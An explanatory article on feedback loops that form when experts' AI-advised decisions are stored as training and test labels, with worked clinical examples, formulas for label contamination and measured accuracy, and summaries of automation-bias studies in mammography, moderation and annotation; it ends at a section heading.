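# Feedback loops when AI-advised human decisions become training labels

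## Advised decisions, unaided decisions and the truth

Organisations increasingly show experts a model's prediction before the experts decide a case. If an organisation then stores the decision as the correct answer and uses it to train or test the next version of the model, a feedback loop forms because the stored answers partly repeat the earlier model's output, including its mistakes. The loop can arise in content moderation, hiring and medicine, though most of the worked examples come from medicine. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review, describes the medical version, in which clinicians accept a wrong recommendation and the algorithm relearns the mistake.

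*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) uses "ML model feedback loop" as the general term for when a decision alters the data that developers later use to train or validate the model. If the stored case and its answer would have been the same whatever anyone decided, there is no such loop.

It is hard to say how often the conditions hold in practice. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, cites American Medical Association figures that more than 80% of doctors use AI and 17% use it for diagnosis, but neither figure measures how many of the resulting diagnoses go back into training data. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) defines feedback loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far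 as possible. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the article takes effect on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the rest.

### One clinic and one patient

In a hypothetical clinic for people who are short of breath, a model uses each patient's chest X-ray, blood tests and vital signs to propose a diagnosis. The doctor sees the proposal, examines the patient and records a diagnosis in the clinic's software. After a year, the developer trains version 2 of the model on the recorded diagnoses, and from then on the doctors see version 2's proposals.

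The clinic is fictional, but close to real arrangements. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians, some of whom saw a model's predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways). In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) build their theory around a healthcare company that retrains a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses. Models are also commonly used on the people whose records trained them. For example, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that Germany's breast screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from its own screening population.

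Suppose a 71-year-old woman comes in with breathlessness and a cough because heart failure has caused fluid to build up in her lungs. The model suggests pneumonia. Without the model, her doctor would have diagnosed COPD, but after seeing the suggestion, the doctor records pneumonia. At discharge, a clerk enters a vague billing code for respiratory symptoms, and the program that builds the training file converts the code to "none of the three".

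| Term | Meaning | In this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The correct answer for the case, whether or not anyone ever observes it | Heart failure |
| Advice | The model's prediction or recommendation, which the doctor sees before deciding | Pneumonia |
| Unaided judgement | The decision the same doctor would make on the same case without the advice | COPD |
| Advised decision | The decision the doctor makes after seeing the advice | Pneumonia |
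| Label | The answer in the dataset that developers treat as correct for training or testing | None of the three |

The clerk's step is easy to overlook. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* took its labels for delirium and sepsis from discharge codes, which vary with coding practice, and its labels for kidney injury from a rule based on laboratory values. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* notes that labels can also come from an expert's reading of an image, a proxy such as the cost of care, or another algorithm. In the simplest version of the clinic, the software copies the doctor's diagnosis into the training file, so the label and the advised decision are the same.

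In that simplest version, the woman's label is "pneumonia". Without the advice it would have been "COPD", which is also wrong. The advice has replaced the doctor's mistake with the model's, and a test that uses this label will count the model's mistake as a success. Label contamination occurs when advice changes labels so that their errors resemble the model's. How much occurs depends partly on the copying rate, *k*, which is the share of cases in which the expert records the advice instead of an unaided judgement. For another patient, copying the advice might replace a doctor's error with a correct answer, so contaminated labels can on average be more accurate than the labels they replace.

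Once a doctor has seen the advice, ordinary records don't show what the doctor would have decided without it. An experiment can closely approximate that unaided judgement by asking for an answer before showing the advice. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once without a model and once with one, in sessions 28 days apart. In the session with the model, each student committed to a diagnosis before the prediction appeared and could then revise it. Those first answers matched the public dataset's labels 60.4% of the time, the same rate as in the session without a model. The extra steps evidently did not change the students' accuracy, so the first answer is a reasonable substitute for the unaided judgement, at least among novices.

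### Why organisations store decisions as answers

The clinic could avoid much of this by training on diagnoses known to be correct, but these are expensive to obtain. Establishing a correct diagnosis may take several specialists, as Sühr and colleagues note, so a company typically trains on all the diagnoses it has, right or wrong, and then grades the model on how well it matches them. Those diagnoses cost nothing extra because doctors have to record them anyway.

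The delay in establishing the truth matters as much as the cost. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent eleven months in 2019 following the managers of a US hospital's radiology department as they assessed five AI tools. The profession's accepted standard for breast cancer is a biopsy or long-term follow-up, and one manager said it takes at least a year to discover that a negative finding was false. Yet when the hospital tested its two breast-imaging tools, it relied on a single radiologist's judgement for most cases and used pathology or a three-month follow-up where it had them. The managers had no outside check at all on radiologists' estimates of a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and one acknowledged that they didn't know whether the radiologist was right.

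The hospital had not yet adopted these tools, so the study explains why organisations fall back on expert decisions in general. The same pressures remain after adoption, when the decisions being recorded are advised ones. A feedback loop can also occur without continuous learning. US rules at the time required each tool to be frozen and any change to be newly approved, but a loop can still run from one approved version to the next.

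Some questions may have no single correct answer. Sühr and colleagues assume that every case has an indisputable one, which suits a tumour that a pathologist can examine under a microscope but suits early arthritis less well. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees assigned 23 of the 50 knee images in the student experiment to a grade that counts as neither clearly healthy nor clearly diseased. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* goes further and argues that people and technologies construct all such reference answers. Even if one doesn't fully accept that claim, the influence of advice is much harder to separate from ordinary disagreement when experts cannot agree on what would make an answer correct.

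### Training, testing and the measures of error

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on past cases as closely as possible. Testing means running the trained model on cases that the developer kept out of training and comparing its outputs with the labels on those cases. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* explains that developers therefore use labels both to train the model and to measure its performance.

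Many diagnostic models produce a score, which the software turns into a yes or no by comparing it with a cut-off called the decision threshold. Suppose the clinic's model scores each patient from 0 to 1 for pneumonia, and the screen shows "pneumonia" at 0.5 or above. Three patients who have pneumonia score 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40, and four who do not have it score 0.55, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. The model catches two of the three cases and raises one false alarm, for the patient who scored 0.55. Its false positive rate, the share of patients without pneumonia whom it labels as having it, is one in four, or 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch all three cases but double the false positive rate to 50%.

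The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The seven patients form twelve such pairs, and the model orders all but one correctly, scoring a positive case 0.40 and a negative one 0.55. The AUC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals deployed, had an AUC of 0.63 when outside evaluators tested it at a large academic centre. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

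AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same after a change that matters to patients. If retraining adds 0.2 to every score in the clinic, the order and the AUC don't change, but with the threshold still at 0.5, the false positive rate rises from 25% to 50%. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop on intensive-care records and found that AUC held steady over repeated updates while the false positive rate kept rising.

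Both measures can be calculated only if someone knows which cases are truly positive. The same is true of model accuracy, *a*, the share of cases the model gets right, and unaided accuracy, *h*, the share the expert gets right without advice. A developer who has only the stored diagnoses can calculate how often the model agrees with those labels, but that rate may be higher or lower than *a*.

In the student experiment, the model's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the public dataset's labels. Baltay and colleagues then rescored the same answers against their panel's labels, using the 27 images that the panel could classify. The gain shrank to 2.4 percentage points, from 78.4% to 80.8%, and was not statistically significant in their main analysis. Restricting the images explains part of the difference, since the public labels also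 gave a small, non-significant gain on those 27. But the researchers still found no significant benefit when they included all 50 images, whichever class they assigned the doubtful ones to. The panel's labels may also be wrong, since its members' initial agreement on the five-grade scale was slight. The researchers conclude only that whether AI assistance appeared to help depended on which set of expert labels they used.

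Medical researchers knew a version of this problem before machine learning. They call it incorporation bias, and it occurs when a test's result helps set the standard used to judge the test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that this often happens when the standard is a clinician's judgement, because the clinician has usually seen the test result, and that it makes the test appear more accurate than it is. A clinic that evaluates its model against advised decisions has the same flaw.

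### Two routes from advice to label

In the recording route, the advice changes what the clinic writes down but not the patient's condition. The woman's doctor writes "pneumonia", for example, but she still has heart failure. The model of Sühr and colleagues follows this route because it holds the patient's true diagnosis constant and lets only the quality of the doctors' labels vary.

The doctor also treats her, sending her home with antibiotics instead of the drugs that would have drained the fluid, and ten days later she is back in hospital. If the developer is also training a model to predict readmission, her label is "readmitted". That label is accurate, but the advice helped cause the readmission. This is the treatment route, and more careful record-keeping would not close it.

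The same advice can affect both the recorded label and the truth it is meant to record. Whether it can affect the truth depends on the question the label answers. Different advice would not have changed the correct answer to "what did she have when she arrived?", but it might have changed the answer to "did she come back?" Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, make nearly the same distinction between decision-independent and decision-dependent targets. In their scheme, a label can be an inaccurate measure of the truth in either setting, but a decision-dependent target adds another problem because nobody observes what would have happened under the decision not taken.

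The errors that enter the training data can also depend on whether the model's advice changes the patient's outcome or only the label the doctor records. Adam and colleagues describe a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. The doctors switch to palliative care, the patient dies, and the next model is trained on a death that seems to confirm the prediction. In their setting, only false positives can feed the loop, because a patient who would die under any treatment dies whatever the model predicts. When the label is the doctor's recorded decision, false negatives can feed it too, because a doctor can copy the model's missed pneumonia as well as its false one. Treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong, when the warning leads to care that prevents the predicted event.

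### Neighbouring feedback loops

The clinic's problem differs from three related ones. The first is selective labels, where outcomes are missing for some cases, as when courts see re-arrests only among defendants they release. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces this problem to data collected under the decision system one hopes to improve. The clinic has a label for every patient, and its problem is the content of those labels. In the policing model of *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017), predictions determine where patrols go and therefore which crimes the police discover. The clinic's model instead influences the answer stored for a patient who would have come in anyway. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies language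 models that train on other models' text, which they can take in directly. In the clinic, one model's output reaches the next model's training data only through a doctor who has examined the patient.

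## How displayed advice enters the recorded label

The simplest way to describe how advice gets into the clinic's labels is to suppose that the doctors record it in a fixed share of cases, *k*, and record their unaided judgement in the rest. A copied diagnosis is right with probability *a* and an unaided one with probability *h*, so weighting each by how often it occurs gives the accuracy of the labels:

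label accuracy = *k*·*a* + (1 − *k*)·*h*

Suppose the only question is whether a patient has pneumonia. The model is right for 85% of patients, the doctors on their own are right for 80%, and they copy the model 40% of the time. The labels are then right in 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 82% of cases, two percentage points more than without copying. In general, label accuracy is *h* + *k*(*a* − *h*), where *h* is the doctors' accuracy, *a* is the model's accuracy, and *k* is the share of cases in which the doctors copy the model. Copying therefore improves the labels if the model is more accurate than the doctors and worsens them if it is less accurate.

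The formula assumes that the doctors copy advice blindly, meaning they are equally likely to copy it whether it is right or wrong, and whether they would have been right or wrong on their own.

### Why copied errors are worse than random ones

Labels that are 82% accurate contain 180 errors per 1,000 patients. Randomly changing 18% of a set of correct diagnoses would also produce 180 errors per 1,000, but mostly for different patients.

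The model is wrong about 150 of the 1,000 patients. The clerk would make errors on 18% of those 150, or 27 patients. Doctors who copy the model 40% of the time would copy 60 of its 150 mistakes. If their own mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they would also misjudge 20% of the other 90 patients, or 18, for a total of 78 errors.

| Source of the 180 wrong labels | Among the 150 patients the model gets wrong | Among the 850 patients the model gets right |
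|---|---|---|
| Random clerical errors | 27 | 153 |
| Copying 40% of the advice | 78 | 102 |

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all 78 wrong labels match the model's wrong answers, including the 18 that the doctors reached by themselves. Training on these labels rewards the next version for making the same mistakes.

Copied errors also don't tend to cancel out in training the way random errors do. Suppose the model's mistakes all concern a recognisable group, such as patients whose heart failure looks like pneumonia on an X-ray. The clerk leaves 82% of that group's labels correct, so a new model with enough examples can still learn the right answer. With copying, 52% of the group's labels are wrong in the same way, so the old mistake fits the labels best. A label in this group is right only if the doctor did not copy and judged correctly, which has probability (1 − *k*)·*h*.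 That probability falls below one half once *k* exceeds 1 − 1/(2*h*), or 37.5% when *h* is 80%.

With more than two possible diagnoses, it also matters which wrong diagnosis is recorded. Random errors on heart-failure patients would be split between pneumonia and COPD, whereas errors copied from the model would all be whichever of the two it tends to suggest.

### When experts copy selectively

Real experts don't copy at a constant rate. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong advice that the expert corrects, and the spoil rate, *d*, is the share of right advice that the expert overturns. However the expert decides when to copy,

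label accuracy = *a*·(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)·*c*

In the simple model, *c* is (1 − *k*)·*h* and *d* is (1 − *k*)·(1 − *h*). In the clinic, these are 48% and 12%, and the new formula again gives 82%. Doctors who were good at telling right advice from wrong would have a higher *c* and a lower *d*.

Doctors probably copy the model more often on hard cases, since they have more reason to defer when they are unsure. Suppose 250 of the clinic's 1,000 patients are hard to diagnose. The model is right for 95% of the easy patients and 55% of the hard ones, and the doctors are right for 90% and 50%, so overall accuracy is still 85% for the model and 80% for the doctors. If the doctors copy 30% of the time on easy cases and 70% on hard ones, their average copying rate is still 40% and the labels are still 82% accurate. But most of the model's mistakes concern hard patients, so the doctors now copy 90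 of its 150 mistakes instead of 60, an increase that the accuracy of the labels does not reveal.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

Displaying a model's confidence could make the labels more or less accurate. It should help doctors question bad advice if the confidence is a good guide to the model's accuracy, but it could make them less likely to do so when the model is confidently wrong. General warnings may not help much. The same review cites a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

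### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure how far advice moves decisions by deliberately showing experts wrong advice. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists each sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

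| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied copying rate, *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% |

The last column is derived from the copying model and does not appear in the study. When the advice is right, a radiologist can be correct by copying it or by judging correctly alone, with a total probability of *k* + (1 − *k*)·*h*. When the advice is wrong, the radiologist can be correct only by judging alone, with probability (1 − *k*)·*h*. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives *k*. This estimate of *k* is rough because it assumes that images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others and that the radiologists copied right and wrong suggestions equally often.

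The rates may not carry over to ordinary practice either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that no AI system generated the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to suggestions they think come from an algorithm.

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, took a real model's recommendations and shifted 30% of them by one category, which made them wrong but not obviously wrong. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms between March and June 2024. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they followed the altered advice 36.1% of the time when they saw it before deciding. The rate was 41.7% in the least experienced pair and 30.0% in the most experienced. Some radiologists might have chosen the same wrong category without the advice, so the copying rate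 was probably a little lower.

When the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the image areas that most influenced the model, they followed the altered advice only 17.8% of the time. The heatmap readings came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that time pressure and giving too much weight to the AI's confidence could explain the remaining errors. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not vary either factor.

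*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes from a commercial AI product, whereas the previous two experiments used invented ones. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 false alarms. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

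The AI's false alarms had no such effect. Among the healthy women whom the AI flagged, the share whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. Only two did so with AI, even though it put three marks on the images. Those marks had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

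In both changes in the NHS experiment, readers flagged fewer women, so a growing reluctance to flag anyone by the second round could explain some of the pattern. But if advice does have this effect, labels made with it would repeat more of the AI's missed cancers and fewer of its false alarms than unaided labels would.

False alarms had much more influence in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time on their own but 23.3% of the time when they saw the AI's marks. Very experienced readers chose it 63.3% of the time with or without AI.

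Experts can also ignore advice that deserves more attention. In a Stockholm screening trial of about 55,000 women, an AI system acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. DOTmed, a medical trade outlet, reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. In the AI-only cases, both radiologists had judged the images normal before seeing the AI's advice. A developer who used the recall decision as the label would store most of these women as negatives, including any whose cancer only the AI had noticed.

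Some changes made after seeing AI advice come from a second look at the evidence rather than from copying. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had changed a category after seeing AI output. Their answers split fairly evenly between noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. The training file doesn't distinguish between these reasons, even though a resident who looks again and finds a real abnormality adds evidence from the image, while one who defers only repeats the model's opinion.

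Which decision is used as the label also matters. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* scored residents' BI-RADS categories separately from their plans for managing the patient. A resident could choose the right category and still follow the AI's wrong advice about what to do next. That advice would then contaminate a training label taken from the management plan, but not one taken from the category.

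### Pre-filled answers

Many labelling tools fill in the model's answer before a person looks at the case. Accepting it then takes one click or none, while correcting it can take several. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, workers tagged 200 quotes from New York community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text labelled as AI-generated, or as answers already highlighted. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

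Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the tags it had suggested. When workers could see the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the format. If we treat the majority as a single expert who copies a suggested tag with probability *k* and otherwise chooses it 40% of the time, agreement with the model is *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.40, so the copying rate was roughly 70% to 80%. The number of quotes tagged with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19 when workers saw the suggestions as plain text.

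The format of a suggestion seems to have mattered less than its presence. All five workers chose a suggested tag 8% of the time when unaided, 28% with the least effective format, and 38% when the answers were already highlighted. Even the least effective format therefore raised the rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 30 for highlighting. Schroeder and colleagues report a significant difference between highlighted answers and no suggestions, but this doesn't establish that highlighting was better than text.

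We also cannot tell from the experiment whether the assisted tags were worse, because the themes are subjective and there was no agreed truth to compare them with. The workers were not specialists, and Schroeder and colleagues think experts might be less suggestible. Annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about speakers' characteristics, see the model's output only after making their first judgement, partly to avoid such anchoring.

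Pre-filled answers did not save time here. Workers with highlighted answers spent an average of 66 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 seconds for unaided workers. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference.

### Pipelines that retrain on advised decisions

An eye-disease system at the National Medical Center in Seoul feeds doctors' answers back into the model, which none of these experiments did. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which draws boxes around signs of diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina. An ophthalmologist always starts from the model's boxes and deletes, adjusts or adds to them. The developers then retrain the model on the result. Over eight rounds in the study, the training set grew from 81 images to 481. The hospital also uses the labelling system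 in its clinical work, and Kim and colleagues state that labels from routine reading "continue to feed model updates".

The study also measured how the boxes affected the doctors. Two ophthalmologists labelled 36 images. For each image, one saw the model's boxes and the other worked from scratch, and they swapped roles halfway through. The doctors took about the same time either way but recorded significantly more lesions with the model's help. Nearly all the extra lesions were microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that doctors easily miss.

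Kim and colleagues regard this as a gain in sensitivity, and it may well be one. But they compared one doctor's boxes with the other's, without an independent check on which lesions were real. By the later rounds, only about 55% of the model's detections on the test images were correct, so the doctors may have accepted some false ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that starting from the model's boxes risks automation bias, and call for a study of how often doctors confirm incorrect boxes. To limit the problem, two doctors must review flagged cases, and the software has a keyboard shortcut that makes false boxes easy to delete. But if the model misses a lesion, a doctor still has to find it and draw the box by hand.

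Google's video moderation is a second documented case, though the details are less clear. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained on moderators' labels to find parts of videos that break the platform's rules. Moderators then saw the models' predictions as hints, at first as a line graph along the video's timeline and later as pre-marked segments to accept or reject. Deodhar and colleagues say they keep retraining the models on the labels that moderators produce with these hints. In three policy areas, the models became 5% to 9% better at finding violations as new labels came in over three months after the first hints appeared. Deodhar and colleagues tested this on labels collected without the pre-marked segments.

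The paper describes how the accept and reject clicks themselves could be used to improve the models but leaves most of that work for the future.

Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign that moderators blindly copied the hints, which were segments marked in advance. Moderators accepted 35% of the hints, close to the 40% minimum precision that the developers had set for them. Of the segments that moderators submitted, 56% did not overlap with any hint, which is good evidence that moderators were searching for themselves. The acceptance rate is weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether moderators accepted the right hints, and accepting 35% of them at random would produce the same rate.

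*The Achilles' Heel of AI* (Cook and Klawa, 2025) proposes a similar cycle for defence and disaster-response imagery. A model labels the images, specialists review the ambiguous or high-risk ones, and the developer retrains the model on the updated labels. Cook works for a training-data organisation and Klawa for a labelling company, and they draw on their experience with US defence and intelligence agencies. But their experiments tested the effects of artificial labelling errors and smaller training sets, so the paper is better evidence that practitioners recommend this cycle than of what happens when they run it. Sending only some images to specialists adds another way for advice to enter the labels, since a confident mistake by the model might never reach a specialist.

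Coding assistants would create the same kind of loop if their developers trained on the suggestions programmers accept. An accepted suggestion is the model's own text, and a single keypress can turn it into a training example of good code. The programmer may have accepted it only as a starting point and rewritten most of it a minute later. Storing the code after those edits would capture the corrections, but the code would still contain any bugs nobody had noticed yet. A rejection is less informative because it doesn't record what the programmer wanted instead.

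Displayed advice could enter preference data in a similar way. To train a chatbot, developers often ask people which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If a rater sees another model's assessment before choosing, that assessment is advice and the recorded preference is an advised decision. As with the New York quotes, there may be no single correct choice, so label accuracy is hard to define. The copying rate is still clearly defined, and developers could estimate it by having some raters choose without seeing the assessment.

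### The UK visa-streaming tool

The best-known alleged example in government is the UK Home Office's "streaming tool", which sorted visa applications by risk, partly according to nationality. It remains unclear whether the feedback loop existed. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a technology campaign group.

The claimants argued that the Home Office counted refusals as "adverse events" and used them to decide which nationalities were suspect. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), they said a nationality on the suspect list would receive more refusals, which would then help keep it on the list. Their barristers, in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), add that the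 tool encouraged confirmation bias among officials who relied on it. If both claims are right, the tool's rating was advice that influenced refusals, and those refusals then served as labels. Updating the list would have been enough to complete the feedback loop, even without retraining a model.

The Home Office suspended the tool from 7 August 2020, before a court could rule on these claims. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office had said that the tool only indicated how much scrutiny an application might need. A later report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, *An inspection of visit visa operations*, described it as a way to identify risk levels in applications. Neither description shows whether past refusals helped set the risk levels, so the feedback loop remains the claimants' allegation.

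The Home Office has since described a newer system, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, in similar terms. ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers*, which covers March to October 2025, reports the Home Office's position that the system directs applications by complexity and does not make decisions. Such a tool can still create a feedback loop if its ratings influence officials' decisions and those decisions influence later ratings.

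## How advised labels distort accuracy estimates

A model's measured accuracy, the rate at which it agrees with the stored labels, depends on how often the doctors copy it. When they copy the advice, which they do in a share *k* of cases, the model is bound to agree with the label. In the other cases, the label is the doctor's unaided judgement, which matches the model's answer at some rate *q*. So

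measured accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)·*q*

Suppose the doctors in the pneumonia example are now more accurate than the model. The model is right for 80% of patients and the doctors, on their own, for 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right for 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of patients and both are wrong for 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. On a yes-or-no question they agree in both cases, so *q* is 68% + 3% = 71%.

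If the doctor never copies the model's advice, the model's measured accuracy is nine percentage points too low, mostly because the developer marks the model wrong whenever it is right and the doctor is wrong. Copying makes this error less common, but it also leads the developer to mark more of the model's mistakes as right.

| Copying rate, *k* | Mistakes counted as successes, per 1,000 patients | Correct answers counted as mistakes, per 1,000 patients | Measured accuracy (true accuracy 80%) |
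|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 120 | 71% |
| 0.31 | 83 | 83 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 115 | 60 | 85.5% |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

At a copying rate of 31%, the estimate happens to be right because the two kinds of scoring error cancel out. If the clinic then gets busier and the doctors start copying half the time, the measured accuracy rises to 85.5%, although the model hasn't changed.

### Choosing between an old model and a new one

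These errors favour the model whose advice the doctors saw, the incumbent, so they can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose the developer has built a challenger that is right for 90% of patients and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the doctors or the incumbent. The challenger agrees with the incumbent on 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74% of patients and with the doctors' unaided judgement on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%. Its measured accuracy is therefore 0.74*k* + 0.78(1 − *k*), or 0.78 − 0.04*k*.

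With no copying, the challenger scores 78% and the incumbent 71%. If the doctors copy half the time, the challenger scores 76% and the incumbent 85.5%. For a copying rate *k*, the scores are equal when 0.71 + 0.29*k* = 0.78 − 0.04*k*, so the worse model scores higher whenever *k* exceeds about 0.21. The experiments described earlier implied copying rates of 37% to 60% among radiologists reading mammograms and roughly 70% to 80% among crowdworkers tagging quotes. Rates in everyday work may be lower, but even much lower rates could still exceed 21%.

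Even a perfect model could score lower than the incumbent. Its score would equal the accuracy of the labels, which is 82.5% when the doctors copy half the time. It would score lower than the incumbent once the copying rate *k* exceeded about 41%, the training threshold derived earlier (1 − 1/(2*h*), with *h* at 85%). Above that rate, a new model loses more points than it gains by correcting the incumbent's mistakes.

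### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that the doctors copy good and bad advice equally often. If they caught every mistake and never overturned a correct answer, all the labels would be right and the measured accuracy would equal the true accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy *a* by (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) − *a*·*d*, where the catch rate *c* is the share of the AI's mistakes that the doctors correct, and the spoil rate *d* is the share of its correct answers that they overturn. Both terms shrink as the doctors get better at judging when to copy the advice.

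When doctors copy the model mainly on hard cases, the labels can also hide how much worse the model does on those cases. In the earlier example, the model was right for 55% of the hard patients and 95% of the easy ones. If the doctors' and model's mistakes are unrelated within each group, the measured accuracy is 85% on hard patients and 90% on easy ones. A developer looking for weak spots would see a gap of 5 percentage points instead of the real 40.

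The value of *q* also depends on whether doctors and the model make mistakes independently. They look at the same X-rays, so they probably get some of the same patients wrong. If half of the doctors' mistakes concerned patients whom the model also got wrong, *q* would rise from 71% to 80%. The incumbent's score would then be correct if there were no copying, but even a little copying would make it too high. Having more possible diagnoses lowers *q*, because two wrong answers need not match.

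Two models can also share mistakes. Suppose a different challenger fixes half of the incumbent's mistakes and makes no new ones. It is also 90% accurate, but it agrees with the incumbent on 90% of patients instead of 74%. When the doctors copy the incumbent half the time, this challenger scores 84%, eight points more than the equally accurate challenger whose mistakes are unrelated to the incumbent's. It still scores below the incumbent, but a developer comparing the two challengers would pick the one that more closely resembles the model already in use.

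*False Confidence* (2026) shows how much shared mistakes can inflate accuracy estimates, in a case where the labels came directly from another model. The researchers scored one model's outlines of the bones in 76 neck images on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap. The outlines scored 0.897 against experts' labels and 0.973 against a second model's output. The two models had trained partly on the same expert labels, and the researchers argue that this gave them similar mistakes. Scoring against the second model's output also reduced the gap between the best and worst age groups from 2.7 points to 0.6 on a 100-point scale.

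Models can influence labels by determining which ones people check, as well as by suggesting answers. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied systems that choose which dictionary sense of a word fits a sentence. They scored each system's unchanged answers on 4,861 items against three successive versions of the labels. With the original labels, a specialised system called SANDWiCH scored 86.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 85.4%. With the newest labels, SANDWiCH scored 85.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%.

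Much of that change probably reflects better labels. At least two of three professional lexicographers had to agree on each new label in the latest round, and nobody told them which sense any model preferred. But they reviewed only 363 items, chosen because at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disputed the existing label. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this selection gives language models a "structural tailwind". As a check, they looked at Claude Fable 5, which came out after GPT-5.5 had helped choose the items. It gained 3.3 points from the latest corrections and GPT-5.5 gained 3.8, so the corrections did not simply favour GPT-5.5. The check is less reassuring about mistakes that language models share, and the lexicographers did not see any wrong labels that the GPT-5.5 variants agreed with.

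### Incorporation bias in diagnostic research

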